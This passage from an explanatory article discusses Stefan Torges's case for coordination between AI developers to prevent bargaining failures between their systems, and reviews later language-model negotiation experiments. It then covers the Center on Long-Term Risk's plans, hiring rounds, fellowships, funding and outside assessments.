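Torges gives two reasons not to rely on AI systems to solve the problem themselves, even though they may become far better negotiators than people. First, training may already have fixed a system's beliefs and sense of fairness, by accident or because its developer wanted a bargaining advantage. Second, choosing a shared rule is itself a bargaining problem, since each rule favours someone. Torges describes this as "incompatibility problems all the way down", because two systems that disagree about the rule need another rule to settle that disagreement, and they may disagree about that one too.

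This regress shows that intelligence does not guarantee agreement, but it does not show that failure is likely. People face the same regress and often end it by following precedent or accepting the first tolerable proposal. Torges accepts that developers face it too, so his case depends on developers being better placed than their systems to reach agreement.

Torges thinks the main advantage today's developers have is that they know little about which rule would favour them. They can still see that a catastrophic conflict would be bad for everyone. In the concert game, a developer with no idea which concert its system will prefer expects 2.5 from either agreement and nothing from a failure to agree, so it has no reason to bargain for one concert over the other. Torges adds that most people fear losses more than they value equal gains, and are not very sensitive to how large astronomical stakes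 are, so they may care more about avoiding disaster than about winning a larger share. He also cites the political scientist Oran Young, who argued that negotiators who don't know the limits of what they could get tend to explore possible deals, while those who do know hold out for the best one. The resulting deal may waste some potential gains.

The argument is plausible, but the timing is difficult because developers must learn enough to take the danger seriously without learning who stands to gain. Torges recommends teaching them how the worst scenarios might unfold, but this could also reveal who stands to gain. A developer with a clear lead may already have a good guess.

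If developers do have conflicting preferences, they are playing Bach or Stravinsky themselves. Torges considers two developers who understand the problem, have the technical ability to solve it and would give up almost nothing by doing so. The result depends on the order of play.

| How the developers choose | What happens | Where it might apply |
|---|---|---|
| One after the other | The follower matches the leader's choice | One developer is clearly ahead |
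| At the same time | They may or may not coordinate | A close race |
| Repeatedly | An agreement tends to last, but either may hold out for a better one | Successive releases of improved systems |

Coordination is thus most likely when one developer is far ahead, but it may matter least then, because that developer might come to dominate anyway. In a close race, one developer could become the leader by visibly committing first, but as in Chicken, there is a risk that both commit at once. Repetition also tempts a player stuck at the less preferred concert to hold out. With the payoffs above, holding out for a round loses that player 2 and gains 1 in every later round if the other gives way. The player would then come out ahead from the third later round, but the other player can make the same calculation and hold out too.

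Developers who do not know about the problem might still solve it by luck. They might tinker with early systems that interact badly until the problem disappears, or all buy the same bargaining software from a third party. They might also build a system together for other reasons, such as sharing costs, which Torges sees as the main motive behind the particle physics laboratory CERN and the Concorde airliner. He thinks developers are less likely to coordinate if they do not know about the problem.

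### Compatible systems or one joint system

Torges describes two ways for developers to coordinate. They could keep their systems separate but compatible, for example by agreeing on a standard of joint welfare, features of the training environment, or common instructions for the people who train the systems to bargain. Or they could build one joint system through a shared engineering project or a full merger.

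| | Compatible systems | One joint system |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | The systems still bargain, so the agreed features have to work | The developers' systems never bargain, provided every developer joins |
| Transaction costs | Technical standards may be hard to negotiate, but developers have little reason to break them | Terms may be hard to negotiate, and combining two teams is expensive |
| Likelihood | Lower costs and the history of technical standards weakly favour this option | More likely among a few private developers who care about the long-term stakes than among rival states |

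Torges tends to prefer a joint system, especially in a close race. It would be harder to abandon than an agreement on features, and it would reduce the pressure to cut corners to win. But the developers would have to combine their aims in one system, and working together might speed up AI development. He expects finding partners to take little effort under either option, because the few relevant developers probably know one another. The main difference is in the effort of running the arrangement afterwards. He knew of no case in which organisations had merged or built a single system to solve this kind of coordination problem.

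His claim that an agreement on compatible features would largely enforce itself holds if any departure causes a failure that hurts both sides. But if the agreed systems are flexible, like the switching agents that Stastny and colleagues built, a developer could gain by secretly making its own system more stubborn, and the others would need some way to check. Torges does note that a change of leadership, or reluctance to pay the immediate costs, could undo an agreement.

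He proposes several ways to make coordination more likely, without endorsing all of them unreservedly:

- Raise developers' awareness, for example with benchmarks that show where AI agents fail to cooperate unless their developers coordinate.
- Strengthen forums such as the Partnership on AI and standards bodies, where developers can trade concessions on one issue for concessions on another.
- Identify solutions that stand out as natural choices, and have the AI safety community promote them.
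- Help developers reach agreements on other matters first, to build trust and working procedures.
- Hold tournaments or shared training in which different developers' systems meet.
- Require developers to test new systems against existing ones in isolation, so that later systems adapt to earlier ones. This could encourage a race to be first.
- Support agreements to build a joint system, possibly only in close races.

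### Objections and later experiments

Torges accepts that advanced AI systems might reason their way to a shared rule by looking for principles that both could accept, but he argues that nothing guarantees that training will favour this kind of reasoning. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) makes a similar case. It argues that better communication and reasoning should help agents that share a goal, but not necessarily agents with conflicting interests and private information. However capable an agent is, demanding more increases the risk that the other will refuse. The paper also argues that aligned agents can still produce disastrous outcomes together. Clifton and Oesterheld are among its more than forty authors, so it is not wholly independent support for CLR's position.

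Experiments on language models are more encouraging. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations over a supply contract between models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. The models reached agreement 98.9 per cent of the time, but took an average of 2.98 rounds, against 1.25 in the theoretical benchmark. Under the experiment's assumptions about the cost of delay, this wasted 21 to 34 per cent of the possible gains. When models negotiated with copies of themselves, the buyer's average share was 40 per cent for OpenAI's models, 50 per cent for Google's and 70 per cent for Alibaba's. Separate development did lead models to divide the gains differently, as Torges would predict, but it rarely prevented a deal.

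The experiment left out much of what worries him. The prompts gave both sides the same initial probabilities, which removed the prior selection problem, and refusing an offer led to delay, not war. The models may also be unusually agreeable. In the bargaining game in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025), language models accepted most offers, while agents programmed to maximise their gains often refused. Torges expects developers to reject systems that accept every offer, because rivals could exploit them.

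It is unclear whether tougher systems would fail to reach agreement more often. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) ran 15,000 negotiations between five frontier models that did not know each other's price limits. The most successful model opened with extreme demands and then made measured concessions. It had the largest share of the gains and the highest rate of deals, while buyers that conceded quickly closed the fewest deals. But when the researchers trained two smaller models on examples of negotiation, the models roughly doubled their share of the gains and reached fewer deals. Further training by trial and error restored the deal rate but reversed some of the increase in their share.

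Results from Bach or Stravinsky itself are mixed. In repeated games for *FAIRGAME* (2025), Claude 3.5 came close to perfect coordination, while Llama 3.1 405B remained largely uncoordinated. In *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (2025), communication consistently helped models coordinate in the prisoner's dilemma but tended to hinder them in this game. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026), models coordinated almost everywhere when they answered directly, but when they reasoned first, one player began to insist on its own preference and coordination declined. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that coordination improved significantly when models were prompted to predict the other player's move before choosing their own. These findings suggest that more reasoning or communication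 is not always enough, though many of the models are old or small by current standards.

A related objection is that AI systems may be similar enough to share a rule from the start. Hammond and colleagues note that systems derived from the same underlying model may find it easier to reason about one another. Torges replies that even identical training methods can produce incompatible rules through random differences, as happened with the LOLA agents. Copies of the same model can also diverge through later training. Hammond and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of GPT-3.5 on American rules for making way for emergency vehicles and another on Indian rules, which require drivers to pull over to the opposite side. The fine-tuned models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for the original models. This supports the premise about separate development, but both drivers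 had the same goal, so it does not show that systems would fail to resolve a conflict of interest. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) is more relevant to that question. It reports that models from different providers increasingly resemble each other in competitive games but not in cooperative ones.

Another worry is that a joint project would concentrate power. Torges leaves open whether such agreements are a good idea overall. He discusses how one system could accommodate disagreements between its developers, but not how everyone else would be protected. This is a serious gap in his case for a joint system, because the more completely the developers merge, the fewer rivals remain to restrain them. Hammond and colleagues count decentralisation among the potential benefits of having many AI systems.

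Competition law might forbid coordination altogether. Torges mentions in a footnote that it could be decisive for commercial developers, and lists its limits as a question for future research. A merger of the leading developers is the more obvious target, but compatible systems could also raise competition concerns, because systems designed to agree easily might do so at the public's expense. Hammond and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations, where adopting pricing algorithms raised profit margins by 28 per cent in markets with two competitors. They also think developers may need to test their systems together but may hesitate to share commercially sensitive information. They suggest that governments could help, for instance through AI safety institutes. That would make Torges's tournaments easier to arrange, but developers would still need to know which agreements the law allows.

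## Annual plans, hiring and fellowships

Between December 2020 and December 2022, Torges posted three long reports to the EA Forum in which CLR reviewed the past year and set out its plans for the next. The reports use "we" throughout, and senior staff wrote the assessments in the second one, so the reports are a better guide to what CLR attempted than to what Torges himself wanted.

### Plans for 2021 and what came of them

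In December 2020 the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) chose two research priorities for the coming year. The main one was to build a field around bargaining between AI systems that learn, using game theory and multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment. The other was malevolence, where CLR wanted to know how much malicious people matter compared with its other concerns, and how AI systems might come to want suffering for its own sake. It was also considering two larger ventures, a separate machine-learning lab and an academic institute, and was already in contact with several universities.

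The results below come from the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Plans for 2022 & Review of 2021*.

| Aim for 2021 | Result |
|---|---|
| Publish technical research on bargaining between learning systems | A paper at two workshops of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference |
| Publish on the governance side of bargaining failures | Torges's article on coordination between developers |
| Assess malevolence as a priority and publish on it | Less progress than planned, because a key staff member was ill for most of the year |
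| Explore a machine-learning lab and an academic institute | Neither founded, but CLR advised a funder that paid for a university lab |
| Investigate whole fields before making grants | Little progress; most opportunities came through existing contacts |
| Have a lead and at least two full-time researchers in each priority area | One lead with a team, one with an assistant and one working alone |
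| Get outside experts to assess the research | Not done, for lack of capacity |

The NeurIPS paper was Stastny and colleagues' study of separately trained agents. Workshops usually review papers less strictly than the main conference does, so acceptance by a workshop is only a modest endorsement. CLR probably did more for the new field by advising the Center for Emerging Risk Research (CERR), a nonprofit funder. Based partly on that advice, CERR committed $15 million to establish the Cooperative AI Foundation and gave Carnegie Mellon University $3 million for a lab led by Vincent Conitzer, Oesterheld's co-author on safe Pareto improvements. It also invested in Anthropic, then a new AI company. Three CLR employees set up the foundation. It is unclear how much of this CERR would have done without CLR.

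CLR judged itself better placed in every respect than a year earlier. But it acknowledged that its best ideas for reducing s-risks were either indirect, such as doing more research, or too likely to backfire to put into practice yet.

The three research leads, Clifton, Emery Cooper and Daniel Kokotajlo, set the research priorities, each choosing topics for themselves and anyone on their team. Clifton's group studied the causes of conflict. Cooper and Kokotajlo planned to work on evidential cooperation in large worlds, the idea that if we act well by other agents' values, agents elsewhere in the universe are more likely to act well by ours. Kokotajlo also forecast AI progress. In 2019, the Effective Altruism Foundation had called its list of topics a menu for researchers to choose from.

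A plan made this way is largely a forecast of what a few people will do, and it can fail if one of them falls ill or leaves. Kokotajlo left for OpenAI in 2022. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2022* (2022), he had made significant progress on a model of evidential cooperation, but he and Cooper still had many ideas to write up.

Clifton's group kept closer to its plan. It had intended to study how AI systems could cooperate by being transparent to one another, and a paper on agents that disclose private information conditionally was accepted for AAAI 2023, a major AI conference. As planned, it also explained its thinking to outside researchers, in a series of posts on when technical work on AI conflict makes a difference. CLR conceded that the series "didn't get much engagement". The group started evaluating specific proposals, including surrogate goals,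 and developing tests of how language models reason about cooperation. It had not shared most of the year's research with its intended readers.

### The 2018 hiring round

Torges's fullest account of how the organisation chose its staff dates from before CLR had its name. In November 2018 he published the Effective Altruism Foundation's review of a hiring round for an operations analyst and a research analyst. EAF received 66 applications in two weeks and put the applicants through four stages:

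1. They sent a CV, answered thirteen questions and took a 40-minute test of abstract reasoning.
2. Those who advanced did paid work tests, with one assignment for the operations job and two for the research job.
3. They had two 45-minute interviews, one about EAF and one about the job.
4. Four finalists did a trial week, all but one of them in the Berlin office, while EAF called their references.

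In the first stage, two people scored each answer from 0 to 5 without knowing who had written it. They scored one question at a time for all applicants and changed the order after each question, so that a strong first answer would not influence how they scored the rest. After seeing the names, they let themselves add people to the next stage but not remove any, and they made no changes. Torges later heard of evidence that hiding names may reduce the number of women hired, and thought this gave EAF some reason to stop. CLR was still scoring blind in 2020, when it also lowered the bar in early rounds for applicants from under-represented groups.

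The round took about 400 hours of staff time, which Torges considered well spent. The first stage may not have picked the right people. Among research candidates, first-stage scores had almost no correlation with work-test scores (−.06), though among operations candidates the correlation was .57.

Torges warned that the samples were small. In a comment, he said a closely related calculation used nine research candidates and seven operations candidates. If the two correlations come from the same people, the usual 95 per cent interval runs from about −.70 to .63 for research and from −.32 to .93 for operations, so the first stage could have been useless or quite good for either job. Only people who had done well in the first stage took the work test, which also tends to hide any relationship between the two scores. Neither score measures how well someone would have done the job.

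EAF offered jobs to two candidates, and Torges was convinced that both were "excellent fits for their respective roles". A year later, EAF listed its hiring among its mistakes. Of the two people it had offered jobs, as a research analyst and an operations analyst, one declined and the other job "did not work out" within the first few months. These were almost certainly the offers Torges described, because the job titles and number of offers match his account, and the Effective Altruism Foundation (2018), in its plans for 2019, mentions a single round for two positions, one of them already filled. The round therefore produced one failed hire. EAF also said that it had been unable to fill the research post, so the person who left was probably the operations analyst. The research vacancy was part of the reason $600,000 in EAF's grantmaking fund remained unspent.

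A declined offer is no evidence against the selection method, and a single departure is only weak evidence. EAF thought it should have hired even more slowly and understood the two roles better beforehand. Torges had already suggested advertising for eight weeks and perhaps offering a four-week trial. Years later, a reader pointed out that such a process would take about seventeen weeks and that few people with jobs could spend a month on a trial. This objection is serious because a long trial would exclude many good candidates before EAF could assess them.

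### The fellowship and the introductory courses

According to Forethought's biography of Torges, he launched CLR's fellowship programme, in which people spend a summer on a research project with a mentor from CLR. The first fellowship, in 2020, lasted three months. CLR received 67 applications and made 11 offers. All 11 accepted, but two postponed until 2021, which left nine participants.

| Year | Fellows | Joined CLR's staff | Would recommend it to a friend |
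|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 9 | At least 4 | No score reported |
| 2021 | 14, in two cohorts | 3 | 9.9 out of 10 |
| 2022 | 9 | At least 1 | 9.5 out of 10 |

CLR also gave two grants as a direct result of the 2020 programme. In 2021, every fellow who answered the survey gave the top score when asked whether they were glad to have taken part.

High scores show that fellows enjoyed the programme and found it useful, but not that their research was good, and fellows hoping for a job or a grant may have been generous. The hires show that the fellowship works as a long trial period, but some of those people might have joined CLR anyway. Other fellows went on to AI safety organisations such as the Alignment Research Center, and CLR acknowledged that it had not systematically assessed how much it had affected such careers. In December 2020 CLR said it was carrying out a more rigorous evaluation of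 the first fellowship, but its next two annual reports gave mainly survey scores and fellows' next jobs. The Future of Humanity Institute, which ran a six-week fellowship for 27 people in 2020, published a detailed review that compared costs with benefits.

The fellows' later work is better evidence. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Research Fellowship* page, the paper by Stastny and colleagues began as a fellowship project, and Daniel Tan developed the work that became inoculation prompting while he was a fellow. Lewis Hammond, a fellow in 2021, went on to the Cooperative AI Foundation and led the survey of multi-agent risks. Nathaniel Sauerberg, a fellow in 2022, later wrote about safe Pareto improvements with Oesterheld. Tristan Cook, another 2021 fellow, was one of those who took over from Clifton. The programme has clearly helped supply the field with researchers,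 but nobody can yet tell by observation whether their work will make s-risks less likely.

The introductory seminars had a more practical purpose, which was to help interested people catch up with CLR's thinking without individual calls. CLR considered this need to catch up a key bottleneck. In early 2021 it ran two seminars with about fifteen participants each, who rated their willingness to recommend them at 4.7 and 4.8 out of 5. In 2022 it ran two "intro fellowships" with seven participants each. Participants rated their willingness to recommend the course at 8.6 out of 10, but gave it 7.7 when comparing it with an ideal one.

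Alongside the courses, CLR's staff held over 70 individual calls and meetings with promising people in 2021 and over 150 in 2022. They thought perhaps five to ten of the people they met in 2022 could become really valuable members of the community. By CLR's account, the community grew only modestly in both years, partly because CLR's caution in talking about s-risks limited its outreach.

CLR has run the summer fellowship every year since 2020, and most of the researchers it hired in the last four years were former fellows. Its *Summer Research Fellowship 2026* (2026) offered eight weeks at £4,925 a month. Applicants filled in a form that could take five minutes, then answered longer questions, took a paid research test (about eight hours for £350), and had an interview. In 2018 Torges concluded that EAF's first form was too long and recommended three to five questions. CLR's short form fits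 that advice, though there is no evidence that it came from him. CLR did not include a reasoning test or a trial week.

Applications for the next fellowship open in March 2027, according to the *Work with us* page of the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR). CLR now introduces people to s-risks through an online reading course, the CLR Fundamentals Program. It has also planned more specialised seminars, on topics such as AI governance and malevolence, for people who already know the basics. In June 2026 it launched a programme for research affiliates, who work independently on s-risk topics, including some outside CLR's main agendas.

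### Money and the Center for Emerging Risk Research

CLR grew quickly while Torges ran its operations. Its budget rose from $1.83 million for 2021 to 236,000 Swiss francs a month for 2022, or about $3.1 million a year at the exchange rate it gave. CLR attributed the higher spending since its move to London mainly to salaries.

CERR paid for much of this. It granted CLR around $1.24 million in 2021, about two-thirds of CLR's budget that year, and CLR warned that it might face serious difficulties without continued support. Because CLR also advised CERR, it had a reason to avoid advice its funder would dislike, and CERR had a reason to keep funding a useful adviser. There is no evidence that CLR's staff recommended the grants to CLR itself, and the two organisations shared many priorities. But CERR's support is weak evidence that an independent funder would have valued CLR's research as highly.

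CERR almost certainly became Macroscopic Ventures, where Torges was managing director. According to the EA Forum's *Polaris Ventures* (2023) entry, CERR was founded in Switzerland in 2019 and took the name Polaris Ventures in July 2022, when it had about $200 million in assets. By April 2026 the same entry had become *Macroscopic Ventures* (2026), which lists CLR and the Cooperative AI Foundation among past grantees and Anthropic among past investments. Idealist's *Macroscopic Ventures* profile also describes a Swiss nonprofit founded in 2019. The EA Forum entry puts Macroscopic's 2025 grants at around $30 million, many times CLR's budget when Torges worked there.

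In December 2022 CLR announced a funding shortfall, which it attributed to "recent events" without naming them. It cut its planned budget for 2023 by 30 per cent, and staff took voluntary pay cuts. These savings stretched its reserves to six months. In the Forum version of the appeal, which Torges posted, the Center on Long-Term Risk set three fundraising goals:

| Goal | Amount | Reserves | Purpose |
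|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | $750,000 | 9 months | Time to seek a large institutional grant |
| Main | $2.17 million | 12 months | Reverse some of the cuts |
| Stretch | $3.18 million | 15 months | Enlarge the team slightly |

A reader asked whether a $1,000 donation would be wasted if CLR missed its goals. Torges replied that this would happen only if CLR became insolvent in the short term, which he thought very unlikely. Even if CLR missed the minimal goal, he wrote, the money could help it avoid or delay downsizing.

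CLR was still unsure of its funding in March 2023, when Torges posted the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Announcing the 2023 CLR Summer Research Fellowship* (2023). CLR could promise only three to ten places and pay of £1,800 to £4,000 a month, depending on its funding. Its finances later improved. For 2026, the Center on Long-Term Risk (2025) sought $400,000 to hire more staff, pay for computing and keep its reserves at twelve months.

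### Outside assessments

In December 2020 CLR planned to have outside experts assess its work, possibly through surveys, interviews and close study of particular papers. A year later it admitted it still had no systematic evaluation of its research, "especially from external peers", citing a lack of capacity and the difficulty of judging work with such unusual priorities. By the end of 2022 it was relying on submissions to journals and conferences and on researchers' comments on drafts it had sent them. Such feedback can expose errors in an argument, but reviewers of a single paper rarely ask whether an organisation has chosen the right problems.

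CLR's December 2022 appeal also included testimonials. Lukas Finnveden, an analyst at Open Philanthropy, thought CLR's focus areas seemed the most important for reducing future suffering and had learnt a lot from its research. Kokotajlo wrote that CLR did the best thinking anywhere on s-risks and cooperation between AI systems. Michael Aird praised the organisation's culture and had drawn on its fellowship when designing another. All three had relevant knowledge, but Kokotajlo had just left CLR's staff, Aird had been a CLR fellow in 2020, and Finnveden's employer had given EAF $1 million in 2019.

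Nate Soares, then executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, another AI safety group, was less flattering. He was glad that somebody was doing CLR's job and credited it with occasional "small amounts of legible-to-me progress". He would have endorsed it more strongly if it had spent less effort on what he saw as "obvious dead-ends", but he considered any progress in such a difficult field laudable.

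CLR deserves credit for printing this in a fundraising appeal. But Soares did not identify the dead ends, so readers could not check his criticism. A reviewer with access to CLR's unpublished work could have tested both the criticism and the praise.
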